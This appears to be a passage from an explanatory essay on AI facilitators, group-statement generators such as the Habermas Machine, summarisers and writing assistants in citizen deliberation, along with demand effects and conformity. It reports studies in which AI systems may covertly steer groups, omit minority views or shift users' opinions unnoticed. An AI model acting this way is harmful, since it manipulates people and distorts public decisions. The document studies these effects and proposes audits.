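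Because of these weaknesses, the 5.5-point figure is not a reliable estimate of what would happen in a real forum. But a facilitator could still plausibly change a decision by repeating proposals, and an organiser who measured only agreement or satisfaction would not notice.

### What participants noticed

When Parisi and colleagues asked participants which round they preferred, significantly more chose rounds with an AI than would be expected if they had no preference. Participants most often liked the summariser for its recaps and the problem-spotter for its good questions. Many also said that the AI had included everyone, with 90 such comments about the summariser and 106 about the problem-spotter.

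Participation did not become more equal, however. Parisi and colleagues measured inequality as the variance in the number of messages the three members sent. The variance was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the problem-spotter, with no reliable difference between them. The problem-spotter made 251 invitations to quiet members to speak over the experiment, with little effect on the balance. Groups also sent slightly fewer messages when an AI was present, about 14 per discussion instead of 15.

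Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", a term that fits participants' comments better than their ratings. After each round, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they had felt heard and understood. The average was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either AI, so the sample as a whole did not feel more included with an AI, although some people praised it for including everyone when they explained their preference. Message counts are also a crude measure of inclusion, since a member who writes twice may have more influence than one who writes six times.

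More worryingly, the paper claims that participants reported greater trust in the process in the conditions where the AI influenced the outcome most. If that were true, trust would be a misleading sign of a fair process. But none of the survey questions listed in the appendix is about trust. The nearest measures are satisfaction with the outcome, which averaged 4.5 in all three conditions, and comfort with the AI, which participants could not rate in rounds without one. The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that people can prefer a facilitator that may be shifting their decisions.

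### Facilitators that learn their own rules

Newer systems may work without a script from an organiser. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) describes a facilitator that develops its own rulebook. The system started with no rules and learned from part of a set of 432 recorded discussions. One model drew lessons from the transcripts, participants' feedback and the outcomes, and another turned those lessons into rules. A third, which the team had calibrated against human judges, compared the interventions the facilitator would make under the new rules and the old ones. Rules that led to worse interventions were dropped, and 53 rules remained after repeated rounds.

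Liu and colleagues then used the learned facilitator in 462 new three-person discussions. It took 24.7% fewer turns and wrote 29.0% fewer words than the facilitator in the earlier discussions, which followed instructions written by people. Participants reported less friction, 1.42 instead of 1.60 on a five-point scale, and felt slightly more comfortable speaking. The two studies had different participants, who began with different attitudes to AI facilitators, so the rulebook may not have caused all of these differences.

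Some of the learned rules should reduce steering. The facilitator stays silent when conversation is flowing, and it tends to ask questions rather than offer numerical templates. Such templates could anchor a group's decision, as GPT-5 mini's ready-made splits might have. The rules are in plain language, and the facilitator cites the ones it is applying whenever it decides whether to speak. An auditor can therefore check its reasons, which would be impossible with a human chair's instincts, although a cited rule may not fully explain what a model says.

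But the system learned from what participants liked, what the judge preferred and whether groups completed their tasks. None of these directly rewards neutrality. If people enjoy hearing their proposals repeated, a facilitator could learn to repeat them, including the unusual ones. A rule that looks fair can also favour one side. Staying silent during quick exchanges could help a majority whose members type fast and agree with each other. Organisers who use such a system should finalise the rulebook before the event, publish it, and compare groups using the same version with groups without AI.

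Liu and colleagues' results show why the last step matters. In discussions of political motions, participants moved towards the motion by an average of 0.15 points on a five-point scale. The shift was the same with the learned rules as with the human-written instructions. This does not rule out an effect of the facilitator, because the same underlying model ran both versions. The shift could have come from what participants said to each other or from a slight bias in the model. Distinguishing the two would have required groups without the AI, and the study had none.

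## Checking statements, summaries and drafts written by AI

In São Tomé, discussion leaders seem to have influenced what their groups reported more than what members privately thought. An AI system that writes up a discussion has similar power, because officials and the public will usually read only the write-up. If participants read the text before giving their final answers, it can also change their opinions. Organisers therefore need to check whether the text matches what people said and whether it changed their opinions.

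### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, studied it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and spent about 15 minutes on each. Members never spoke to each other. All their contact went through the machine, in these steps:

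1. Each member privately writes an opinion, usually with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates.
4. The machine treats the predicted rankings as votes and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. Members rank the winners themselves, and a real count picks one.
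6. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and members rank those too.
7. Members choose between the winning first version and the winning revision.

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs. A statement that beats every other in head-to-head contests wins, and near-identical statements do not split the vote. Suppose a group is discussing chatbot memory, and the candidates are A (chatbots should remember users), B (they may remember users who can delete their history) and C (they should remember nobody). The second model predicts these rankings:

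| Members | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|
| Two supporters | A, B, C |
| A third supporter | B, A, C |
| Two opponents | C, B, A |

B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so the group sees the compromise. If the model had wrongly predicted that the third supporter would put A first, A would have won both its contests and the group would have seen a one-sided statement. The count also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so three members who slightly prefer A can outvote two who cannot accept it.

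The real vote offers some protection, but only among the statements that reach it. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) explains that members rank the four winners of a simulated election. The system has already discarded the other 60 of 64 drafts, which nobody has seen. This matters because, according to Tessler and colleagues (2026), the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to make the statements popular. A draft may win that election by answering an uncomfortable argument well or by leaving the argument out.

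### What people thought of the statements

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by randomly choosing one person in each of 75 groups to write statements for the others. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human one 44%. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. The mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine would outperform an experienced mediator.

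A separate panel of 155 readers found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. However, their judgements did not differ reliably on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The comparisons on fairness and minority views are more relevant to detecting steering than the 56%.

In three sets of groups, participants preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might simply have valued a text they had worked on, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Revisions the AI generated with the critiques still ranked higher than revisions generated without them.

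### How far opinions moved

The researchers measured agreement within each group by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's. A group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five discussions.

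Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions but received no group statement. Agreement in their groups did not change, a statistically significant difference from the groups that used the machine. This suggests that exposure to other views alone does not explain the rise in agreement in the machine groups. But the groups without a statement also wrote no critiques, and nobody announced a winning statement to them. Members who learn which statement won also learn where their group stands, and they could conform even if the text doesn't persuade them.

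The article's summary says that people in this condition "directly exchanged views", but they did so by reading and rating paragraphs, not by talking. None of the experiments compared the machine with a group whose members talked to each other.

An AI mediator may be no better than a human one at bringing people together. Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where a human mediator's statement won, and suggest that private mediation itself may produce it, whether a human or an AI writes the statement. The evidence is weak because people in those rounds had also read an AI-written statement, and because the human's statement may have been more likely to win in groups that were ready to agree.

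Participants reported more movement than the eight points show. They said they had moved closer to the group's opinion in 30.1% of rounds, moved in some other way in 4.6% and not changed in 60.3%. Yet in 66.6% of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of their current view. So in at least a quarter of rounds, people reported no change of mind but preferred the machine's statement to their own. It may have expressed their opinion better than they had, or it may have been broad enough to fit several opinions.

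The side that began larger grew more often (in 29% to 32% of rounds) than the smaller side (20% to 26%). The statements themselves did not seem to neglect minorities. The researchers estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first versions, exactly the minority's average share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised versions. But this weight reflects only where a text falls between "agree" and "disagree", so a vague statement near the middle could score as well as one that set out the minority's reasons.

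### Whether bias in the machine could explain the shift on asylum

In April and May 2023, the team ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit, had recruited them to match the British population. They met for an hour a week for three weeks, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Opinion shifted on five of the questions, but the evidence is strong only for the first two below.

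| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The assembly included no expert testimony or fact-finding. A participant who didn't know how many people apply for asylum could find out only if another participant wrote it down. The new majority on asylum may reflect what people think after considering their neighbours' opinions, but it is poor evidence of what an informed public would think.

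In all five shifts, people moved towards agreeing with the proposal they had been asked about. The shifts do not follow one party's programme, since national pride is usually a conservative theme. Opposition to universal free childcare rose from 33% to 41%, which could be chance, and opinion on Brexit did not change. A model that generated arguments for proposals more readily than against them would tend to produce such shifts towards agreement, and the six models that Bruinsma's team tested on Swedish politics behaved roughly this way.

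Tessler and colleagues tested for such a bias. For each group and question, they calculated what share of the machine's statements leaned further towards agreement than the group's middle opinion. They checked whether groups with a higher share moved further towards agreeing. The estimated slope was 0.11, with a standard error of 0.07 (p = 0.15), and they conclude in the article's summary that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI".

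That conclusion is too strong. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.25. If both quantities are proportions, as the description suggests, the estimate means that about 5.5 more people in every 100 would move towards agreement in a group whose statements all leaned that way than in a group whose statements were evenly balanced. At the top of the interval, the difference would be about 12 in every 100, as large as the whole rise in support on asylum.

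The researchers used software that turns text into numbers to place each text on a scale from "agree" to "disagree". When they placed participants' own opinions this way, the positions accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the same people's survey answers. Imprecision of this kind usually pulls an estimated slope towards zero, which makes a real effect harder to find.

Even a precise slope could not show the effect of a tilt shared by every group, for the same reason that comparing groups cannot show the influence of a single AI facilitator. Suppose that in four groups 70%, 80%, 80% and 90% of the statements lean towards agreement, and that support rises by 12, 10, 14 and 12 points respectively. The correlation between the share of such statements and the rise in support is zero, yet the common tilt may have caused the entire average rise of 12 points.

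The average share of statements leaning towards agreement would be more informative than the slope, but the article reports only the slope. DeepMind has published the data it used to train and evaluate the machine, so outsiders could try to calculate the average for asylum and for prisons. A figure well above 50% would be a warning sign, though supporters might also have given the machine better arguments. The finding about human mediators doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns members of a group moving closer to each other, whereas the asylum result concerns many groups moving in the same direction.

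### The dispute over what the machine is for

Some critics object mainly to the idea of deliberation behind the machine. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, notes that participants contribute four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate, always alone, so nobody has to defend an opinion to someone who disagrees with it. He also argues that the design treats agreement as the required result, while Habermas sees it as something people should be open to when they argue. By that standard, a group fails if it discovers that its positions are irreconcilable, even though it has learned something.

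In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that the machine removes friction between people, which he argues helps them understand the values behind a disagreement. The experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust each other more. Without such measures, he writes, it is hard to tell democratic engagement from an illusion of consensus.

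*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) raises a similar doubt that bears directly on steering. Participants may have reasoned their way to common ground, or the machine may have found wording that all of them could accept. For example, it might write that chatbots "should remember users only with appropriate safeguards". A supporter of chatbot memory might take this to mean a delete button, while an opponent might take it to mean that chatbots will hardly ever remember anything. Both could endorse the sentence without changing their views. Vague wording explains the high ratings better than the survey results, because it gives people no obvious reason to change their answer to the original question. Some participants did change their answer, though the experiments cannot show why.

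Tessler and colleagues replied to Sætra in their 2026 paper. They accept that private mediation may lose trust and empathy, but argue that it also frees people from the wish to please others in the room. They consider it an open empirical question whether a good and lasting proposal needs personal contact. They add that a face-to-face forum leaves out nearly everyone the decision affects. A group statement can also record that members agree on one point and disagree on another, and people remain free to reject it.

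The reply is convincing on social pressure, because participants in the 2024 experiments almost never reported feeling any. But people who defer to a group because they think it is probably right would not report pressure either. A statement may also describe a disagreement, but the machine will show that statement only if it predicts that members will rank it above the alternatives.

The 2026 paper also concedes that seeking endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements. It suggests working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all the clusters. One advantage is that people could inspect the text at every stage. But a 20% minority spread evenly across the tables would have only two members at each. If each table's statement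 gave them one clause, each cluster would start from ten statements that all favoured the majority.

Another proposal, *Habermolt* (2026), takes people further out of the process by having AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. It identifies human attention as the remaining bottleneck, because participants still have to read, write and come back. If only the representatives weigh the arguments, any agreement they reach is a prediction about their users and cannot show that the arguments persuaded anyone.

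### Whether minority views survive a summary

The same problem arises in summaries of large consultations, usually without a vote or critiques to correct them. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had 18 models summarise them. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated some of the summaries. The researchers trained a small model to imitate these ratings and used it to score the other summaries.

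To test how well the models represent people with minority views, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They asked each writer whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. On a scale from 0 to 1, every model represented the people who said yes less well than the other writers. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in overall quality.

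The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as one person's argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Most models represented these opinions less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. The two kinds of minority overlapped by less than 10%. Many people with unusual arguments did not know their arguments were unusual, and some who felt alone in their opinion had written much the same as everyone else.

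The size of these gaps is uncertain because a model did the scoring. Its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, which is moderate but better than any general-purpose model achieved. People who considered themselves a minority often wrote hesitantly, saying for example that they were not sure and needed more data. The model might rate hesitant opinions as badly represented whatever the summary contained.

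A gap does not always mean that a summary is unfair, because a summary that gives each view space in proportion to its support will contain more of what a typical majority member thinks. Omitting a view altogether is a more serious failure, and an average score cannot distinguish it from a brief mention. Giving the models more opinions to summarise does not solve the problem, since their scores rose up to about 100 opinions and then levelled off.

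### Assistants that change what people write and think

AI can influence a consultation even earlier, when it helps participants word their opinions. Tessler and colleagues suggest that an AI coach could help people who find it hard to express themselves, but warn that one-to-one coaching could also manipulate them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that supports this warning.

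Researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Whenever writers paused, a suggestion appeared, which they could accept word by word or ignore.

People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people without one. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The critical assistant moved opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. The researchers had not asked for opinions beforehand, because stating a view might have committed people to it. Random assignment largely makes up for this, since groups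 of about 500 should have started out with similar opinions. However, the study can't show how many individuals changed their minds.

Convenience explains only part of the effect. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the assistant still influenced the posts of people who spent four to six minutes writing them. Posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. Gradual persuasion should have made them lean further as people wrote, so it is not an obvious explanation either. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that some people may have inferred their opinions from what they found themselves writing, which would be steering rather than persuasion.

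Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

A follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. Naaman also worked on the first experiment, so this is not an independent replication. An earlier version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that warning people about possible bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. The information in the suggestions did not fully explain the shift. According to Scientific American, attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text, so an organiser can't rule out influence by checking that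 participants typed every word themselves.

The assistant in the first experiment was deliberately one-sided, so an ordinary one would probably have a weaker effect. But *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that any assistant has to choose which framings, examples and arguments to offer.

People also tend to leave AI drafts unchanged. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals as a rating, bullet points or a paragraph. An AI model turned each response into a paragraph, which participants were asked to edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in small ways. Some drafts were presumably accurate, but a model given only a rating has to invent the reasons. If an organiser collected such drafts, a summary could match every submission and still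 differ from what participants would have written.

### Checks on the text

The first check is to trace each sentence of a statement or summary back to the contributions that support it, which exposes anything the AI added. In one session on compulsory voting, for example, the Habermas Machine's winning statement proposed that the government find non-coercive ways to raise turnout, which no participant had suggested. The idea may be good, but readers should know that it came from the machine. An organiser can mark such sentences and ask participants to approve them separately.

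Checks should also trace in the other direction, from each contribution to the text. If 40 of 1,000 people write about users who depend on a chatbot's memory because their own is failing, and no sentence in the summary draws on those contributions, this tracing makes the omission obvious. An AI system can propose the links, but people should check the contributions it leaves unmatched, because AI reviewers are poor at noticing what is missing.

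Participants can judge whether the text represents their views fairly, but the organiser needs to report each side's ratings separately. If 75 supporters of a proposal rate a statement 9 out of 10 and 25 opponents rate it 3, the average is 7.5, which hides the opponents' low ratings. It helps to ask participants whether the text gives their main reason in words they would accept, since people can dislike a conclusion and still find the account of their views fair. The organiser should also seek out people with unusual arguments, because many of them won't identify themselves as a minority.

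Organisers using a system like the Habermas Machine can compare its predictions with participants' real rankings of the statements. If the predictions are right for 80% of pairs of statements among majority members but only 60% among minority members, the simulated election works less well for the minority. Tessler and colleagues propose showing participants the predictions about them so that they can correct mistakes.

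Comparing versions reveals choices that are hard to notice in a single text. An organiser can give the same contributions to models from several companies and to a human writer, then ask readers who haven't seen the contributions to estimate what percentage of contributors supported the proposal. If readers of one version estimate 80% and readers of another estimate 55%, at least one version is misleading. Agreement between the versions is less informative, because the models may share a bias.

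Mirrored sets of opinions can reveal a lean shared by all of a system's statements, which the slope in the asylum test could not. The organiser gives the system recorded opinions from three supporters and two opponents, then from two supporters and three opponents, and repeats this with many different people. Readers rate how far each statement favours the proposal, from 0 to 10. An even-handed system might average 6 for the first kind of group and 4 for the second. Averages of 7 and 5 would mean its statements lean towards the proposal by one point. Human writers should also write statements from the same sets, because the supporters may have argued better.

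The organiser has to vary what people read to find out whether the text changes their opinions. Some groups can read one model's statement, some another model's and some a human writer's, and everyone can answer a private survey before and after reading. To test a writing assistant, the organiser should ask participants to write their opinion unaided first, and keep that version. A random half can then revise it with the assistant while the other half revises without it. If the two halves answer a later survey differently, the assistant has influenced their opinions as well as their wording.

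## Telling persuasion from conformity and demand effects

Varying the briefing, the facilitator or the summary can show that something in a forum changed opinions, but not how. Three participants who arrive opposed to chatbot memory may all leave in favour of it, one through persuasion, one through conformity and one through a demand effect. Asking them why may not help, because the participant who wanted to please the company is unlikely to say so, and the one who followed her group may sincerely believe that the arguments persuaded her.

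But the three would probably react differently if the organiser changed the conditions.

| What the organiser changes | Accepted an argument | Followed her group | Wanted to please the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents the arguments but hides what the group thinks | Still moves | Stays opposed | Still moves |
| Reports what the group thinks but not its arguments | Stays opposed | Still moves | Still moves |
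| Says the company expects people to be opposed | Still moves | Still moves | Stays opposed |

Persuasion, conformity and demand effects usually act together on the same person, so an organiser can't sort participants into types. But they can estimate how much each influence added to the average change in views by varying the conditions for randomly chosen participants.

### Measuring demand effects by creating them

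Organisers can't stop participants from guessing which answers the organisers want, but they can override the guess by saying which answers they expect. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) told some participants that they expected high answers and others that they expected low ones. If these messages are at least as strong as any hints participants had already picked up, the average answer participants would give if they weren't trying to please lies between the two groups' averages.

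The method rests on a simple model, in which a participant chooses the answer *a* that gives the highest value of

*v*(*a*) + *φ* × *a* × *E*

Here *v*(*a*) is how much she likes the answer for her own reasons, and *φ* is how much she wants to please the researchers. *E* is her belief about which answer they want, and it ranges from −1 (certain they want a low one) to 1 (certain they want a high one). The second term is zero if she doesn't care what they want or has no idea what it is. The researchers can't set that term to zero, but they can push *E* down in one group and up in another.

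Suppose that a forum and its comparison group start with the same level of support for a proposal. Just before the final survey, the organisers tell a random half of each group that they expect high support and the other half that they expect low support. The invented results are:

| Final support | Told to expect high support | Told to expect low support |
|---|---|---|
| People who deliberated | 66% | 60% |
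| Comparison group | 52% | 50% |

These figures are consistent with an effect of deliberation between 8 points (60 − 52) and 16 points (66 − 50). A wish to please may still explain some of the effect, but not all of it, because the range excludes zero.

The messages in the original experiments described what "participants who are shown these instructions" would do, so the researchers did not have to lie about what they expected. The statement was true in both groups, because the researchers did expect each message to push answers in the direction it named.

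De Quidt and colleagues tested how much people change their choices to match what researchers want. About 19,000 people took part online in eleven standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger. The researchers told one group that they expected higher choices and the other that they expected lower ones. The average gap between the groups was 0.13 standard deviations, and it grew to 0.6 when the researchers instead said "You will do us a favor" by choosing a higher or lower amount. In the sharing task, people gave away 38% of the money when the milder message favored giving more and 32% when it favored giving less. With the stronger message, they gave 43% and 25%. In a separate test of the stronger message, about 65% of people complied, 30% did not change their choice and 5% did the opposite.

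Political surveys seem less sensitive still. For *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 people. In one, some participants read an article about a planned white supremacist rally that stressed free speech, while others read a version that did not. Telling people what the researchers hoped to find did not change the results of any experiment in the expected direction. The researchers then offered some people 25 cents to confirm the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the offer increased the effect in one experiment by 14 percentage points, but it had no detectable influence on people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics.

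Other researchers have mostly reached similar conclusions. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an ill-intentioned researcher could manufacture a result by signalling what they wanted to find. Even strong signals did not remove or reverse the effects under study, in the laboratory or online. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports a null result from another 2,254 participants. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that the potential impact of demand effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

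Demand effects vary a lot between studies, however. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately signalled a hypothesis. The signals moved answers towards the hypothesis by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, but another such study would likely find an effect between 0.46 in the opposite direction and 0.89 in the expected one. For comparison, the total effect of the Tanzanian deliberation on support for cash payments was 0.29. An organiser therefore can't assume that demand effects will be negligible in a particular forum.

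### Why a weekend forum may differ from an online survey

Participants have far more opportunity to pick up what the organisers want in a forum than in an online survey. Mummolo and Peterson explain that laboratory participants get most of their hints from dealing with researchers in person, which is impossible in a typical online survey. Forum participants spend hours with a facilitator and may meet the sponsor's staff. An AI facilitator has no facial expressions to read, but it may still give hints by thanking people for some remarks, following up on others and displaying the sponsor's name.

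People at a forum also pay more attention than the online respondents, many of whom could not pick the hypothesis from a short list minutes after reading it. In the sharing and investment tasks, members of a representative panel who passed an attention check responded more strongly to the researchers' signals than those who failed. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots at a forum have probably noticed who is funding it.

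Demand effects also depend on the study's design. A participant in a survey experiment normally sees only one version of the material and doesn't know what others have seen, so if she wants to help the researchers, she has to guess how. In a Deliberative Poll, any participant can work out from the repeated survey that the organisers are interested in whether opinions change. She may not know which direction they prefer, but she may feel that if she listened properly, she should have changed her mind a little. This would increase gross change without necessarily affecting net change.

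Paying people more does not always make them less eager to please, and de Quidt and colleagues suggest this may be because they want to return the favour. A free trip and a fee could have the same effect on forum participants. But participants who distrust a company may resist whatever they think it wants, and they could make up a much larger share of a forum run by an AI company than the 5% in the online experiments.

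These differences make the method harder to apply. One sentence at the top of a questionnaire may influence participants less than two days of hints, in which case the true figure could lie outside the calculated range. Too many defiant participants would also make the range unreliable. A participant could also treat the organisers' prediction as information, assuming the organisers know how informed people usually respond, and change her answer without wishing to please anyone.

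Organisers can partly check for the first problem by asking people at the end what result they think the sponsor wanted. If most of those who received the "low support" message still say that the company wanted high support, the message was too weak. A better but more expensive approach is to vary the hints throughout the event. If a company and a university jointly run a forum, for example, the company's name and staff could be prominent in a random half of the groups and the university's in the other half. A difference in the results would show the host's influence, but not the influence of hints that both hosts give.

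### How discussion can make a group more extreme

Demand effects come from the organisers, but participants also influence each other. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, argued that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans. For example, people who somewhat favour gun control will favour it more strongly after talking to each other. If the median punitive award that jurors choose individually before they confer is $1 million, the jury will probably settle on a higher figure.

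He gives two main reasons. The first is social influence, which includes both wanting a good reputation and believing that other people probably know something. The second is that a group that leans one way has a limited pool of arguments, most of them favouring its own side.

In a hypothetical group of ten, seven people support chatbot memory and three oppose it. Each person knows a different argument for her own side. After a full discussion, everyone has heard seven arguments in favour and three against. A supporter now has six more arguments for her view and becomes more confident. An opponent who weighs all ten arguments equally may change sides. Everyone responded to reasons rather than pressure, but the same process would have led a group that began with seven opponents to the opposite view.

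Polarisation alone is therefore not evidence of conformity. The ten people were persuaded, although the mix of people in the room determined which arguments they heard. Hiding the group's opinions would not have helped, because the arguments themselves were unbalanced. The remedy is to supply the missing arguments, and Sunstein noted that Fishkin's groups, which receive materials on each issue, don't systematically polarise. He also saw a difficulty with the usual advice to mix people with different opinions, because organisers can't decide which opinions a group needs without first making some judgement about the issue.

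### The pattern in 21 Deliberative Polls

Fishkin's team looked for signs of social pressure in 21 Deliberative Polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. The polls covered 139 issues, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs. For each pair, the team compared opinions before and after deliberation on a scale from 0 to 1 and checked for three patterns.

| Pattern | How the team measured it | Share of cases | Average size |
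|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | Fall in the spread (standard deviation) of the group's opinions | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | Movement of the group's average towards the nearer end of the scale | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | Movement of the group's average towards the initial view of its men, its better-educated members or its richer members | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

The team reasons that if social pressure were driving opinion, all three patterns should appear in well over half of the cases. If people were weighing arguments, each should appear about half the time, because arguments may reduce polarisation as easily as increase it. The results are much closer to the second prediction. On average, groups moved slightly away from the extremes, and better-off participants moved a little further towards everyone else's views than everyone else moved towards theirs.

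Only homogenisation was clearly more common than its opposite, and the average amount was tiny. In a group of twenty with widely spread opinions, two people from opposite ends moving a tenth of the scale towards the middle would produce slightly more homogenisation than this. Yet participants moved by about a fifth of the scale on average. If most of this movement had been towards the group's average, opinions would have become much less spread out than they did.

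This is good evidence that Deliberative Polls do not routinely produce the strong conformity that their critics fear, but weaker evidence that they produce none. Suppose that social pressure narrows the spread of opinion in a group by 0.05, while frank discussion reveals disagreements that widen it by 0.04. The measure would show a net narrowing of only 0.01, as it might for a group in which almost nothing happened. The measure of domination would also miss a persuasive individual unless the group moved towards the average view of people like that individual.

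More importantly, the test, like comparisons between facilitators, can miss an influence that all the groups shared. If a slanted briefing or a sponsor's hints moved everyone up the scale by 0.1, the spread within each group would stay the same. Groups that started above the midpoint would count as polarising and those that started below it as moderating, so average polarisation across many issues could be near zero. We can therefore learn about pressure within groups from the results, but very little about demand effects.

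### Linking changes of mind to particular arguments

Another approach is to examine what people said in the discussion. If participants are being persuaded, their opinions should change more where they heard good arguments. In *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (2015), the political scientist Sean Westwood found that well-justified arguments in small-group discussions consistently predicted changes of opinion when they were made by participants engaging directly with one another. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) also connects opinion change with the uptake of well-reasoned arguments, though the link depends on how researchers define a good argument. It adds that opinions can reorganise in complex ways that standard measures of polarisation miss.

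These findings count against the idea that discussion is only a social ritual. But nobody randomly assigned the arguments. People who are already reconsidering may ask better questions and so get better answers. The most articulate speaker at a table may also be the one others are most inclined to follow, and a participant could adopt her conclusion because she sounds knowledgeable. In either case, a transcript would show a good argument followed by a change of mind.

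Random assignment to groups removes part of this problem. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, used data from a large deliberation on American fiscal policy that seated participants at random. One person might sit among conservatives and another, with identical views, among liberals. If their opinions later differ by more than chance would explain, the people they sat with must have influenced them.

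The paper's statistical model treats each survey answer as a real preference plus random error, and defines persuasion as a change in the real preference that results from talking to the group. It estimates changes in people's general left-right outlook separately from changes on the particular policy, because someone may come to accept a tax rise for a specific reason without becoming more left-wing. The model can then test whether groups with a strong initial lean became more extreme, as Sunstein's law predicts, and the paper's title indicates that they did not.

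However, this definition of persuasion also covers sincere conformity, because a participant who defers to the people at her table has really changed her preference. Esterling and colleagues can separate real influence from random fluctuations in survey answers, and can show what form that influence took across groups. But to tell whether reasons or deference changed participants' preferences, an organiser has to control whether they receive reasons or just other people's opinions.

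### An experiment that separates arguments from the verdict

An organiser can separate persuasion from conformity after a forum by running an experiment with people who did not attend. Everyone states an opinion on the proposal and is then randomly assigned to read one of four pages. The first contains the main arguments from the forum on both sides, the second says only that eight of the ten members of a group supported the proposal, the third contains both, and the fourth contains neither. Everyone then answers the original question again. Suppose support rises by the following number of points for each page.

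| | No verdict | Group's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 1 | 5 |
| Arguments | 7 | 12 |

The 1 point in the first cell would have happened anyway. Arguments add 6 points (7 − 1) without the verdict and 7 points (12 − 5) with it. The verdict adds 4 points (5 − 1) without arguments and 5 points (12 − 7) with them. Together they add 11 points (12 − 1), and the arguments account for somewhat more than half of that.

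The one-point difference between 6 and 7 could easily be chance, so the organiser should not make much of it, though people may find arguments more convincing when they know that others accepted them. With final support near 50%, an organiser who compared only the final answers would need about 3,900 people for an 80% chance of detecting the verdict's average effect of 4.5 points. Detecting the one-point difference would take more than 300,000. Using the earlier answers in the analysis would reduce both numbers, but probably not enough to make the second practical.

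This design could also show whether agreement rose under the Habermas Machine because participants read the group statement or because they learned that it had won. Some participants could see the statement without being told it had won, while others could be told how the group had split without seeing any statement.

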